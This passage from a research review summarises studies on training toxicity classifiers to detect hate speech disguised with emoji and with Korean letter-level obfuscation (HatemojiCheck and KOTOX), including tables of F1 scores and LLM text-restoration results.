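| After round 1 | 0.769 | 0.837 | 91% | 18% |
| After round 2 | 0.762 | 0.842 | 88% | 15% |
| After round 3 | 0.755 | 0.844 | 90% | 18% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round, which added about 2,000 sentences. Detection rose and false positives fell slightly, while performance on text without emoji hardly changed. The label-flipping pairs probably contributed to the improvement, but Kirk and colleagues did not train a version without them.

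HatemojiCheck is a fairly independent test because it was built from templates and checked by different annotators. The retrained classifiers caught 83% of the cases where an emoji replaced a group's name. When emoji replaced two words at once, they caught 70% to 79%, up from 3%.

After the first round, the classifier still had one fault unrelated to emoji, which was that it flagged 55% of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman".

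The same team designed both sets around similar uses of emoji, and neither set contains real posts. The results also don't cover emoji chosen for the sound of their names.

### Korean

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents KOTOX, a training set built from 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral. Korean writing groups consonant and vowel letters into syllable blocks, so a writer can disguise a word by changing one letter in a block. The researchers disguised each pair in three versions, each combining two to four rules, and applied the same rules to both sentences. The rules change a word's sound or look, switch scripts, rearrange syllables and spaces, or insert symbols and emoji.

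They trained three classifiers, which are smaller than LLMs, on either the plain or the disguised sentences. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | Tested on | Before training | Trained on plain | Trained on disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Plain | 0.793 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| XLM-R | Disguised | 0.568 | 0.537 | 0.896 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | 0.333 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| RoBERTa | Disguised | 0.336 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
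| HateBERT | Plain | 0.366 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| HateBERT | Disguised | 0.363 | 0.659 | 0.717 |

Training XLM-R on plain sentences made it much better at classifying plain sentences and slightly worse at classifying disguised ones. Training it on disguised sentences improved both, so there is no evidence here that a moderator has to lose accuracy on ordinary posts to handle disguised ones. The neutral sentences were disguised in the same way, so a classifier could not have scored well by flagging every odd spelling.

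HateBERT handled disguises based on sound best, making errors on 27% of the sentences containing them, compared with 36% of those with inserted symbols or emoji. These rates are only a rough guide, because every sentence combines several methods of disguise. But the low error rate for sound is the reverse of the Chinese pattern in CNTP, and it fits the idea that an alphabet leaves part of a disguised word intact.

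Lee and colleagues tested detection only on disguises made by their own rules. They collected 144 disguised reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, but used them to test whether LLMs could restore the original text. They scored each restoration from 0 to 100 by how closely its sequence of characters matched the original. Training on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's score from 11 to 22 on the reviews and from 15 to 36 on KOTOX itself. Two Korean-focused models also improved, reaching about 30 on the reviews.

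The training therefore partly carried over to disguises that people wrote. Even this test wasn't fully independent, because the researchers derived their rules from disguised text on some of the same sites. Three native speakers averaged 82 when restoring KOTOX sentences, so the trained models still did far worse than human readers.
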